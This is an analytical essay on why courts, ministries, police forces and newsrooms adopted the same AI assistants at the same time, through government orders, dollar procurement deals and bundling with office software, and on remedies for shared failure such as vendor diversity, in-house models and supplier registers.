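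It can also be unclear which decisions are mistakes. A newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* points out that the judges' response to sympathy could reflect either fallibility or wisdom. Sympathy can lead a judge to treat two similar defendants differently for no good reason, but it can also lead a judge, an official or a reporter to notice that an established rule is unjust. If all three worked from drafts by a model that followed precedent regardless of sympathy, fewer people would be likely to question the rule.

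## Why do separate institutions adopt the same tools at the same time?

A judge, an official and a reporter will all work from one model's drafts only if their employers adopt it, and most of those employers decide separately. If they decide years apart, they can learn from one another. Suppose a court, a ministry, a newspaper and a police force adopt an AI assistant at two-year intervals, and it has a fault that takes 18 months of use to discover. Only the first institution will be using the assistant by then. If all four adopt it in the same month, the fault can affect all four, and none of them will still be working the old way.

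Between 2024 and 2026, many institutions adopted AI at about the same time. Heavy workloads, tight budgets and low prices explain much of the timing, but they don't explain as well why so many ended up with the same product.

### More work for fewer people

In March 2025, about 77,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. That was roughly twice as many as at the end of 2019. Police had long complained about paperwork, and Axon told them that officers can spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, though this figure may be too high because Axon was selling a product to reduce that work.

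News organizations were losing staff. Business Insider, an American news site, cut 21% of its workforce in May 2025. In the memo announcing the cuts, chief executive Barbara Peng wrote that the company was "going all-in on AI" and that more than 70% of employees already used the business version of ChatGPT regularly. The Washington Post laid off about a third of its staff in February 2026.

Governments wanted to spend less on administration. In March 2025 British ministers promised to cut departments' administrative budgets by 15% by the end of the decade. More than 300,000 people left US federal jobs that year, and the federal chief information officer told Nextgov in August that the administration hoped AI could make up for some of the losses.

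These pressures had largely separate causes. The pandemic delayed trials, newspapers lost advertising and readers, and politicians chose to shrink the civil service. Institutions turned to AI at about the same time partly because usable products went on sale within months of each other. Microsoft began selling Copilot to large organizations in November 2023, and Axon released Draft One five months later.

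### Orders to use AI

On April 3, 2025, the White House budget office told executive agencies to speed up their use of AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave the major agencies until September 30 to publish a strategy for removing obstacles to AI. Agencies also had to share AI code and models they had commissioned, unless an exception applied. Sharing saves money, but it can also spread one agency's mistakes to others.

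The order covers independent regulators, which are supposed to keep some distance from the White House, but not the courts, Congress or its auditor. Agencies must still be able to stop using AI that performs badly in consequential decisions, and Vought advised them to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor.

That July the White House followed with an AI Action Plan, which recommended giving advanced language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* quotes the recommendation.

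The military received the most direct order. On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff to make GenAI.mil part of their daily work (Arroyo, 2025). The tool first appeared as a pop-up on some Pentagon computers, and a few employees suspected a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Hegseth confirmed that it was real (Lopez, 2025). A month later, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, planned to extend the platform to all classification levels and have project leaders demonstrate progress every month (Department of War, 2026).

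The military also began moving older tools onto GenAI.mil. The Chief Digital and AI Office's *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, a separate program for searching defense policies, would move there in June 2026. Staff who had used both programs would then depend on GenAI.mil for policy searches too.

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in March 2025 that officials shouldn't spend time on tasks that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Government contracts for AI projects reached £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025).

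Government orders can explain why ministries and armed forces adopted AI together, but not why a newspaper did so in the same year. No minister ordered newspapers to adopt AI, and judges in England and Wales make their own rules for using it.

### AI for a dollar

American agencies could also try AI for almost nothing. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, negotiated deals under its OneGov program. In August 2025, it announced that an agency could have ChatGPT for $1 a year (GSA, 2025). The previous contract price was $191 per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would pay $1 instead of $191,000. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI made offers within the next seven weeks.

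| Company | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for $1 per agency | No license fee and 50% off usage, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Google | Gemini for $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the latest to February 28, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude for $1 | An extension to the end of October 2026, then 40% off usage |
| xAI | Grok for $0.42 per agency | The longest of the first offers, so renewal comes later |
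| Microsoft | Copilot free for up to 12 months, for users of its G5 office suite | Closed to agencies that hadn't opted in by September 30, 2026 |

The prices for Gemini and Grok come from two more announcements, by GSA (2025) in August and GSA (2025) in September.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. GSA later put the savings from these deals at about $1.4 billion, but the real saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. An agency that would have paid for 50 subscriptions at the old price saved $9,550, even if 1,000 people now have access.

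Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, warned before the renewals that the low prices hid later costs. She told a webinar that most people stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance, and she argued in a paper that agencies would lose their bargaining power once staff depended on it. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, argued instead that the government loses bargaining power when every agency negotiates alone, because it buys the same thing several times on different terms.

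So far the renewals don't clearly support either of them. According to a reseller's page, Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user, but GSA extended the existing deal instead (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). OpenAI and Anthropic still offer discounts but now charge for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI waives its license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and requires no minimum spending (OpenAI, 2026, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*).

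An agency's bill now depends on how much its staff use the tool. If each of 1,000 employees uses $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at full price, the agency pays $60,000 a year after the 50% discount. This is far more than $1 but less than a third of what 1,000 subscriptions used to cost. If average use rises above about $32 a month, the agency pays more than it would have for the old subscriptions. Gartner analysts say such bills are hard to predict, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

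OneGov is good evidence about the timing of adoption. Five companies made their offers between early August and late September 2025, as agencies were finishing the strategies that the White House had ordered. The Anthropic and Google agreements were due to expire at the end of the same month in which OpenAI renewed its own (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). OpenAI's new terms are open to the federal courts, Congress, and state and local governments as well as federal agencies. A court and the police department whose cases it hears could therefore both face a new price on January 1, 2029.

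OneGov does much less to explain which product an agency would choose. When five competing tools cost about a dollar or less, price is no reason to prefer one, and an agency can afford to try several.

### Rules, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same line of work become so similar. They called the process institutional isomorphism and described three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from public expectations and from organizations that others depend on, such as a government that funds or regulates them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who can't tell which method works often copy an organization that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take similar courses, join the same associations and learn the same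 ideas of good practice.

DiMaggio and Powell thought that the first organizations to adopt something new usually want to perform better, while later ones may adopt it because respectable organizations are expected to have it. They drew on research by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker into American cities that began hiring civil servants on merit. Features of a city, such as the size of its immigrant population, helped predict whether it adopted the reform early, but they predicted later adoption poorly, once merit hiring had become normal.

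The same test could work for AI. If courts with long backlogs adopted assistants first and courts without backlogs soon followed, imitation could plausibly explain the second group's adoption. The test would require adoption dates for many courts.

The clearest evidence is for coercive pressure, as in Vought's memo and Hegseth's order. Central purchasing can have a similar effect without an order. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public procurement, interviewed more than 50 practitioners and experts, mostly in the United States and Europe. It found that central technology offices increasingly negotiate AI contracts for all departments, so fewer people choose the product.

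The judiciary of England and Wales gives an example of normative pressure. In its updated AI guidance of April 2025, it told judges they could use Copilot Chat, the basic version of Microsoft's assistant. The Judicial College, which trains judges, provided a guide to the tool, according to Family Law's *Judicial guidance on use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The guidance also covers clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers. Because the judiciary warns about chatbots in general but explains how to use Copilot Chat, that tool becomes the respectable choice.

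Evidence of imitation is weaker. For *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), Felix Simon interviewed 134 news workers at 35 organizations in the United States, Britain and Germany, along with 36 experts. He found that competition, financial trouble, hype about AI and uncertainty about it all helped push publishers to adopt it. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account, in which organizations copy each other when they are uncertain. But a publisher that watches its competitors may also be learning something useful from them.

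People inside an organization influence one another. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) found that managers, colleagues' demonstrations and informal conversations encouraged staff at the British benefits ministry to use Copilot. Imitation can also slow adoption. In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), some users said they were less likely to use the tool if their colleagues or managers were hesitant. Both findings concern individuals, but DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about whole organizations.

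In *Isomorphism through Algorithms* (2018), Robyn Caplan and danah boyd applied the theory to Facebook's news feed, arguing that news organizations grew more alike as they adapted their work to it. Editors didn't have to copy one another, because they were all adapting to the same system. Caplan and boyd were writing about an algorithm that chose which stories readers saw, but newsrooms could also adapt their work to what an AI assistant does well.

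The theory has a more basic limit, because it explains similarity only within a field. Courts copy other courts and newspapers watch other newspapers, but a judge doesn't gain respectability by using the same software as a newspaper. DiMaggio and Powell did count suppliers as part of a field, and they noted that a few large consulting firms spread the same ideas widely. A supplier or consultant that works in several fields could make a court and a newspaper alike even if neither pays attention to the other.

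### An assistant that arrives in an update

Copilot Chat reached all judicial devices in England and Wales as part of what Family Law calls a "conventional update". Judges already used Microsoft's programs for their email and documents, so nobody had to choose among competing AI assistants and install one. The courts had in effect narrowed the choice years earlier, when they picked an email system.

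Bundling, or supplying one product along with another, is effective because much of the effort of adopting software has nothing to do with the software's quality. An institution that buys an AI assistant from a new supplier has to check the assistant's security, agree on a contract, set up accounts and decide which files the assistant may open. An institution that already uses Microsoft has done most of this. Practitioners told the Open Contracting Partnership that public bodies can often get AI tools through the cloud or office software they already have, and that some of these tools never go through procurement.

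In the United States, Microsoft offered a free year of Copilot to agencies that already used G5, its most expensive office suite (*Accelerating AI adoption for the US government*, 2025). GSA (2025) gave agencies until September 2026 to opt in, with discounts on some products for up to 36 months. Agencies that missed the deadline are no longer eligible, according to the reseller Carahsoft's page *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*. Because of the deadline, agencies that were unsure about AI had a reason to decide before they had learned much, and in the same months as every other agency.

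Bundling, unlike isomorphism, explains why institutions with little in common can adopt the same tool at the same time. A court, a ministry, a police force and a newspaper may share only their office software, but if its maker adds an assistant, all four can receive it within weeks. Institutions that already depended on Microsoft, as the outage of November 2026 exposed, then also depend on the same AI model.

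A bundled tool can still be a sensible choice for a court. Artificial Lawyer's *UK Courts Roll Out Microsoft Copilot For Judges, Update GenAI Rules* agreed that judges were better off using Copilot inside their own secure system than using a public chatbot. But it suggested that a selection of specialized legal tools might be better still.

### Is everyone just choosing the best tool?

A simpler explanation may be that Copilot saves time and institutions have noticed. British trials give this some support, although they measured time in different ways.

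| Trial | How it measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve government organizations, 20,000 licenses | Estimates by 7,115 users | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Work and Pensions, 3,549 licenses | Survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Business and Trade, 1,000 licenses | Diaries from about a third of users, and a few observed tasks | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost, depending on the task |
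| Health service, more than 30,000 staff | Not explained in the announcement | 43 minutes saved a day |

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimated that users saved an average of 26 minutes. Users picked a range of time saved, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the highest range, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. The study had no comparison group. Only about a third of license holders answered, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 license holders would be about 9 minutes.

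The benefits ministry also surveyed non-users and adjusted for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, so its lower figure of 19 minutes is more credible. But that figure is still based on people's own estimates, and the ministry didn't assign licenses at random or measure anything before the trial.

NHS England said that Copilot could save 43 minutes per person per day, which it equated to five weeks a year. Hospital staff may gain more than office staff because they write many letters and discharge notes. But without knowing how the trial measured time, nobody can tell whether the extra minutes come from the kind of work hospital staff do or from the way their time was measured.

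The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings more strictly, counting time as lost when people discarded Copilot's output or did something only because they had Copilot. With this correction, the apparent saving from each use of Copilot for presentations fell from 0.8 hours to zero. Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting documents, but generating images and scheduling meetings took longer with it.

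The department also watched six users and five non-users at work. Copilot users summarized a report more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes for the others. In Excel they were slower and made more mistakes, although users' diaries had recorded time savings on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain these results. Still, the Excel result is a reason to be careful with the other trials' estimates, since people can believe a tool is saving them time when it isn't.

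The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't contradict the other trials, because productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and it collected little data on it. Some people also spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may have done them good without producing more work.

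Copilot cost $30 a month when it went on sale, which is cheap enough that a manager doesn't need strong evidence to buy it. If it saves 19 minutes a day, it saves a little over 6 hours in a month of 20 working days. For an employee who costs $40 an hour, the license pays for itself if about an eighth of that time goes to useful work. Users also liked it. Half of those surveyed at the benefits ministry had been extremely interested in getting a license, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it.

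So usefulness can explain why institutions adopted an assistant, but it is a weaker explanation for why they adopted the same one. These trials compared working with Copilot to working without it. They didn't compare it with Claude, Gemini or a specialized legal tool, so they can't show that Copilot was the best choice.

Copilot also suited some jobs better than others. In the Department for Business and Trade, legal and policy staff found it less suitable than human resources and communications staff did, because legal and policy work depends on nuance and exact wording. Policy teams in the cross-government trial had trouble when sources disagreed. Judges' work also requires exact wording and involves conflicting sources. If institutions chose tools purely on performance, courts would be among the most likely to want something different. Yet judges received Copilot Chat in April 2025, before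 the government published any of the three evaluations. The Ministry of Justice then reported buying full licenses for senior judges that July, a month before the results for legal staff came out.

The benefits ministry also gave Copilot Chat to all its staff that April, although its trial had covered only the licensed version and only staff in central offices. The ministry had finished collecting the trial data by then and may have known the early results. Copilot Chat cost nothing extra, so the ministry had less need to prove its value first.

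Bundling and central purchasing are the best-supported explanations for why separate institutions use the same product. They may also have copied each other to look respectable, but so far little evidence distinguishes this from ordinary learning. None of the trials tested what happens when courts and the ministries they oversee use the same assistant.

### Slow, partial and refused adoption

Even a direct order doesn't get everyone to use a tool. The Chief Digital and AI Office counted more than 1.6 million users of GenAI.mil in its first six months, out of about three million people who could have used it.

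In the cross-government trial, about 80% of license holders used Copilot at least once a month, which is a low threshold for adoption. Up to 71% used it in Teams, up to 24% in PowerPoint and up to 23% in Excel. Some people in the Department for Business and Trade held back from using it because of AI's effect on the environment. The benefits ministry gave no licenses to staff in job centers during its trial, so the officials who met claimants kept working as before. Many American federal judges don't use AI in their judicial work.

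Different parts of one government can also treat the same vendor differently. GSA renewed its agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Wilkinson writes that Anthropic's relations with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid.

Some institutions tried a tool and turned it down. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tested Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, for three months and decided against it in 2025 because it hadn't saved officers much time. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized experiment by Ian Adams and colleagues with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, likewise found that officers who used the tool didn't write their reports any faster. Microsoft, in its account of Axon, had promised that the tool would cut the time in half. An institution that tests a tool on its own work can therefore decide against it even when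 the seller promotes it and neighboring institutions have adopted it.

Staff can also slow adoption. The union contract for Politico's journalists required the company to give notice before introducing certain AI tools. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in its use of two AI tools, including one that produced live summaries of political events.

People who refuse an official AI tool may still use others. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization hadn't approved. If they choose different tools, their office could become less dependent on any one model. But their managers won't know which models they use, and many of the staff may have picked ChatGPT.

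One institution can also stop another from adopting a tool. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police chiefs that it would not accept reports written with AI because it worried that an officer might sign one without noticing an invented detail. Local police could still buy Draft One, but they would have little use for reports the prosecutor wouldn't accept.

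## What would keep these institutions from failing together?

Most remedies weaken one coupling factor, a feature that exposes several institutions to the same cause of failure, and leave others in place. For example, the prosecutor in King County refused police reports written with AI. This closed one route by which errors could pass from police to court, but the police and the court could still lose their email in the same outage.

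| Remedy | Coupling factor it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Dependence on one company's servers and decisions | Errors common to most models |
| Staggered updates | The same change arriving everywhere at once | Faults that stay hidden for longer than the delay |
| Practiced manual procedures | Loss of the old method when the tool stops | Wrong answers from a tool that still runs |
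| Disclosure of the underlying model | Dependence that nobody knows about | The dependence itself |
| Contracts that allow exit | A supplier the institution can't leave | The months it takes to move |
| Models run by the institution itself | Changes and withdrawal by the developer | Faults already in the model |
| Tasks kept free of AI | The shared model's influence on those tasks | Its influence on all other work |

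Staggered updates have both worked and failed, and they delay fixes. Programs that stayed on an earlier version of LiteLLM avoided the malicious code in March 2026, but Microsoft's gradual release in July didn't reveal a defect that took more than three months to cause trouble.

### Leaving a shared supplier

The right to leave a contract is of limited use until a replacement is ready. England's health service, for example, is keeping Palantir until 2029 while it holds a new tender.

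The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is further along with its office software. It is moving its whole administration, with 60,000 computers, from software made by Microsoft and other big technology companies to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and change. Dirk Schrödter, who runs the state premier's office, told Niemeyer (2026) that the state must be independent. In September, heise online (2026) reported that the premier's office had replaced its email and office programs and now ran largely on Linux instead of Windows, with more than 200 people there having switched.

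A state that runs its own email keeps it when Microsoft's servers fail, and no foreign government can order a supplier to switch it off. But the state has to find and fix faults in the system itself, and its staff have to learn new programs. Only 49% of staff rated the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026).

Other German states are following, some slowly. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern has replaced Microsoft's SharePoint with an open-source program and wants to give up Microsoft Office too (Swiss IT Magazine, *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern will sich auch von MS Office verabschieden*). It is working with a neighboring state on new systems for more than 50,000 employees (taz, *Digitale Unabhängigkeit*, 2026). Hamburg wanted to leave Microsoft in 2020 and was trying again in July 2026 (Mehammer, *Hamburg prøver igjen å bryte med Microsoft*,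 2026).

When a whole state moves at once, its institutions can still fail together. If Schleswig-Holstein's courts, police and ministries all end up on the same open-source programs, one bad update could stop all of them. The courts could then fail on the same day as the ministries they are supposed to check, even though they would no longer fail with courts in Manchester.

### Running the model in-house

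An institution can also run a copy of an AI model on computers it controls. The US military did this with Claude, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies. Running its own copy protects an institution from sudden changes to the model, but the institution is left with the old model's errors until it installs a new version. It also has to test that version itself, which few courts or newspapers can afford.

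Some news organizations have gone further and developed their own models. The BBC was working on several. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, spent $40 million on a model called Thomson, but started from someone else's open model.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is much cheaper. In 2025 Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing center released one called Apertus, together with its training data and methods. A court could run Apertus itself and find out what went into it, which it can't do with Claude or GPT, but Apertus is a weaker model. And if the ministry and the newspaper downloaded Apertus too, all three would again share one model's mistakes, and no supplier would be watching for them.

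### Does it help to buy from different vendors?

The most common advice is to avoid depending on one company, and this works very well against outages. If a court and a police force share a supplier that fails one day a year, they lose their tools together every year. If they use two unrelated suppliers that each fail one day a year, their outages fall on the same day about once in 365 years.

Using different vendors also helps when a government or a developer withdraws a model. The Pentagon, for example, moved most of its classified work off Claude within months. But a second vendor helps only if whoever pressured the first can't also pressure the second. The International Criminal Court left Microsoft over fear of American sanctions, then lost a Dutch supplier for the same reason.

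The advice is much weaker against wrong answers. Suppose a police force's AI tool misses 5% of the problems in its case files. If the court uses the same tool and nobody looks further, the court misses the same 5%. If the court instead buys a rival tool that misses 8%, including four-fifths of the problems the police tool misses, 4% of the problems get past both institutions. The court has then taken on a worse tool and a second contract to reduce joint misses by only a fifth. If the rival missed just one-fifth of the problems the police tool misses, joint misses would fall to 1%, and the worse tool would be well worth having.

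The benefit could be close to either figure. To find out, the court would have to run both tools on a few hundred of its own old files and count the problems that both missed.

### Training models that fail separately

Developers might be able to train models whose errors overlap less. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

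The simplest method is to collect four times as much data and train each of the four institutions' models on its own share. If each model then has a 5% chance of getting a particular case wrong, all four will get it wrong once in 160,000 times (0.05⁴).

The paper's main result concerns models that must share training data. Chance affects training through which examples the data happen to include and through random choices the training program makes. Suppose the program is very stable, meaning that with the same random choices, it nearly always gives the same answer on a given case even when it learns from different data of the same kind. Its mistakes then depend mainly on the random choices, so training several models on the same data with fresh random choices gives each one a nearly independent chance of being right.

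Let q be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, which must be below one half, and let r be the chance that changing the data changes the answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all k models being wrong is at most

(2q + √r)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √r of the datasets the developer could have drawn. If q is 0.05 and r is 0.01, four models will all be wrong at most once in 625 times (0.2⁴), for at least 90% of datasets. Four copies of one model would all be wrong once in 20.

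But the data needed for such stable training grows roughly with 1/r², which in this example could mean thousands of times the usual amount. Cohen and colleagues themselves consider splitting the data more practical, unless the developer needs the stability for some other reason.

No method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one benefits claim in 1,000 rests on an unusual kind of evidence. A random training set of 1,000 past claims has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such claim, and then every model trained on it may reject valid claims of this kind. With 5,000 past claims, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models gives false security in such cases unless their data are independent.

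Courts are a long way from being able to use this work. The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantees cover only yes-or-no classification, not models that write summaries. It is also written for people who train models, while courts buy theirs ready-made.

The paper's appendix covers products built from one foundation model, which is closer to a court's situation. Suppose half of the foundation models a vendor might have used would lead to an error on a certain case 2% of the time, and the other half 18% of the time. Four products built on four separately trained foundation models would all be wrong about once in 10,000 times, while four built on the same one would all be wrong about once in 1,900. Retraining only the products generally can't remove a blind spot in the foundation model, so people who adapt an open model and consider the result their own may still have its blind spots.

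### How finance treats suppliers that everyone uses

Banks also depend on a few technology companies, and financial regulators have begun to supervise those companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology service contracts. European supervisors collected these registers as the first step in deciding which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19 suppliers, which now come under direct oversight, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains. The list includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. In January 2026 British and European regulators agreed to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

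The British regime for "critical third parties" took effect for its first suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on July 13, 2026. They must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also file a yearly self-assessment (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). Regulators can investigate them and make and enforce rules for them (HM Treasury, 2024). Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

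On November 17 the Treasury added five companies to its list of critical third parties, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. One of them, the payments company Form3, runs its service on several clouds so it can survive the loss of one, but its customers all still depend on Form3.

It is too early to tell how much the British regime achieves. Microsoft had been under it for four months when its email servers failed in November, but the regime covers only particular services to financial firms, which may not have included email.

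The regime also has little to do with AI so far. A committee of MPs had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. None of the nine companies is mainly an AI developer, though Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to AI models. Because the regime is about resilience, it is better suited to dealing with a model that stops working than with one that keeps running but gives every bank the same wrong answer.

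### Do courts, police and newsrooms have anything similar?

Courts, police forces, ministries and newspapers in Britain have no comparable regime. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers in other sectors, "much like" the financial regime, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, but those sectors are mainly energy, transport, health, water and digital services. SC Media's *UK cybersecurity bill excludes government, sparking debate* reports that the bill leaves out central and local government. The bill hadn't become law by October 20, 2026, when Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a new government amendment.

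The EU's equivalent, the NIS2 directive, does cover many public authorities, but it excludes courts, parliaments, and public bodies that work mainly in policing or defense. The press isn't among the sectors it covers.

The British bill would still give courts and newspapers some indirect protection, because it sets security duties for data centers and for companies that manage other organizations' computers. The government expects the bill to cost less than £150 million a year. Sanjana Mehta, an expert witness, urged MPs to include public administration, partly so that government would set an example (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2026). The minister defended a narrower exclusion, for computer service companies under public control, by saying that they must already follow the government's own security strategy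 (also from Parallel Parliament).

Such a strategy can make each department more secure without addressing what the departments share. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, made this point about industrial equipment in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026). She said one flaw in a widely used device can cause a "common mode failure" across several sectors, even if every operator follows the rules. The minister had already said the bill would let regulators designate suppliers that posed a risk of systemic disruption, but he called this "a very high bar". Another MP complained that the government couldn't say how many small firms this would affect or what it would cost them.

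One proposed amendment would address this shared dependence by requiring companies that manage other organisations' computers to limit how many customers they serve in one sector, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). Such a limit could still let one company serve a court, a police force and a newspaper, since they belong to different sectors.

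Copying the financial regime exactly would also give ministers another way to put pressure on newspapers. Under that regime, ministers decide which suppliers to designate, and they would have the same power over a newspaper's suppliers. Courts and publishers could instead copy only DORA's first step and keep their own registers of suppliers and models, which they could compare without a regulator. Their vendors would have to cooperate, as LexisNexis already does by listing its models. The registers would need good protection, because an attacker could use them to find the software that the most institutions share.

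### People who can still do the work

Manual procedures protect an institution only if somebody can still carry them out. American federal courts could go back to paper after the SolarWinds attack, but the British tax authority lacked the experienced staff to keep up its payroll check.

Practicing without AI takes time that managers would rather use for something else. For the records office that needs six days to catch up after a day without its AI assistant, working by hand one day a month would use about a third of its spare capacity. People who asked for records that day would also wait longer.

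Keeping AI out of a task makes most sense when the task is to check another institution's work. The rules in England and Wales come close to this by letting judges use AI for summaries but requiring them to read the underlying documents. The King County prosecutor's ban may not have slowed the police much, since tests by two other forces found that the report-writing tool saved little or no time.

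A newsroom can't easily avoid using AI to sort a huge leak, but it can check what the AI rejects. Suppose a tool marks 10,000 documents as unimportant. Reporters read a random sample of 200 without AI and find two that matter. The tool has then probably missed about 100. The estimate is rough, but it takes a few days' work and doesn't depend on any other model being right.

### What variety costs

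The best tool for one institution is often the best for the others too, so if they use different tools, some will have a worse one. A court that buys a weaker tool to be independent of the ministry will make more mistakes in the many cases where nobody has done anything wrong.

People with identical claims may also get different decisions. If two district courts use tools that disagree on 4% of claims, and judges follow the tools, the outcome for one claimant in 25 depends on where they live. Giving all trial courts one tool and the appeal courts another would avoid much of this.

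Variety also leaves more systems to secure. Suppose that any program has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the police, the prosecutor and the court all use one program, there is a 5% chance that all three are exposed. With three different programs, the chance that all three are exposed falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to about 14%. This tradeoff helps keep the institutions working, but it puts a sealed witness statement that all three hold at greater risk, because an attacker needs to break into only one of them to read it.
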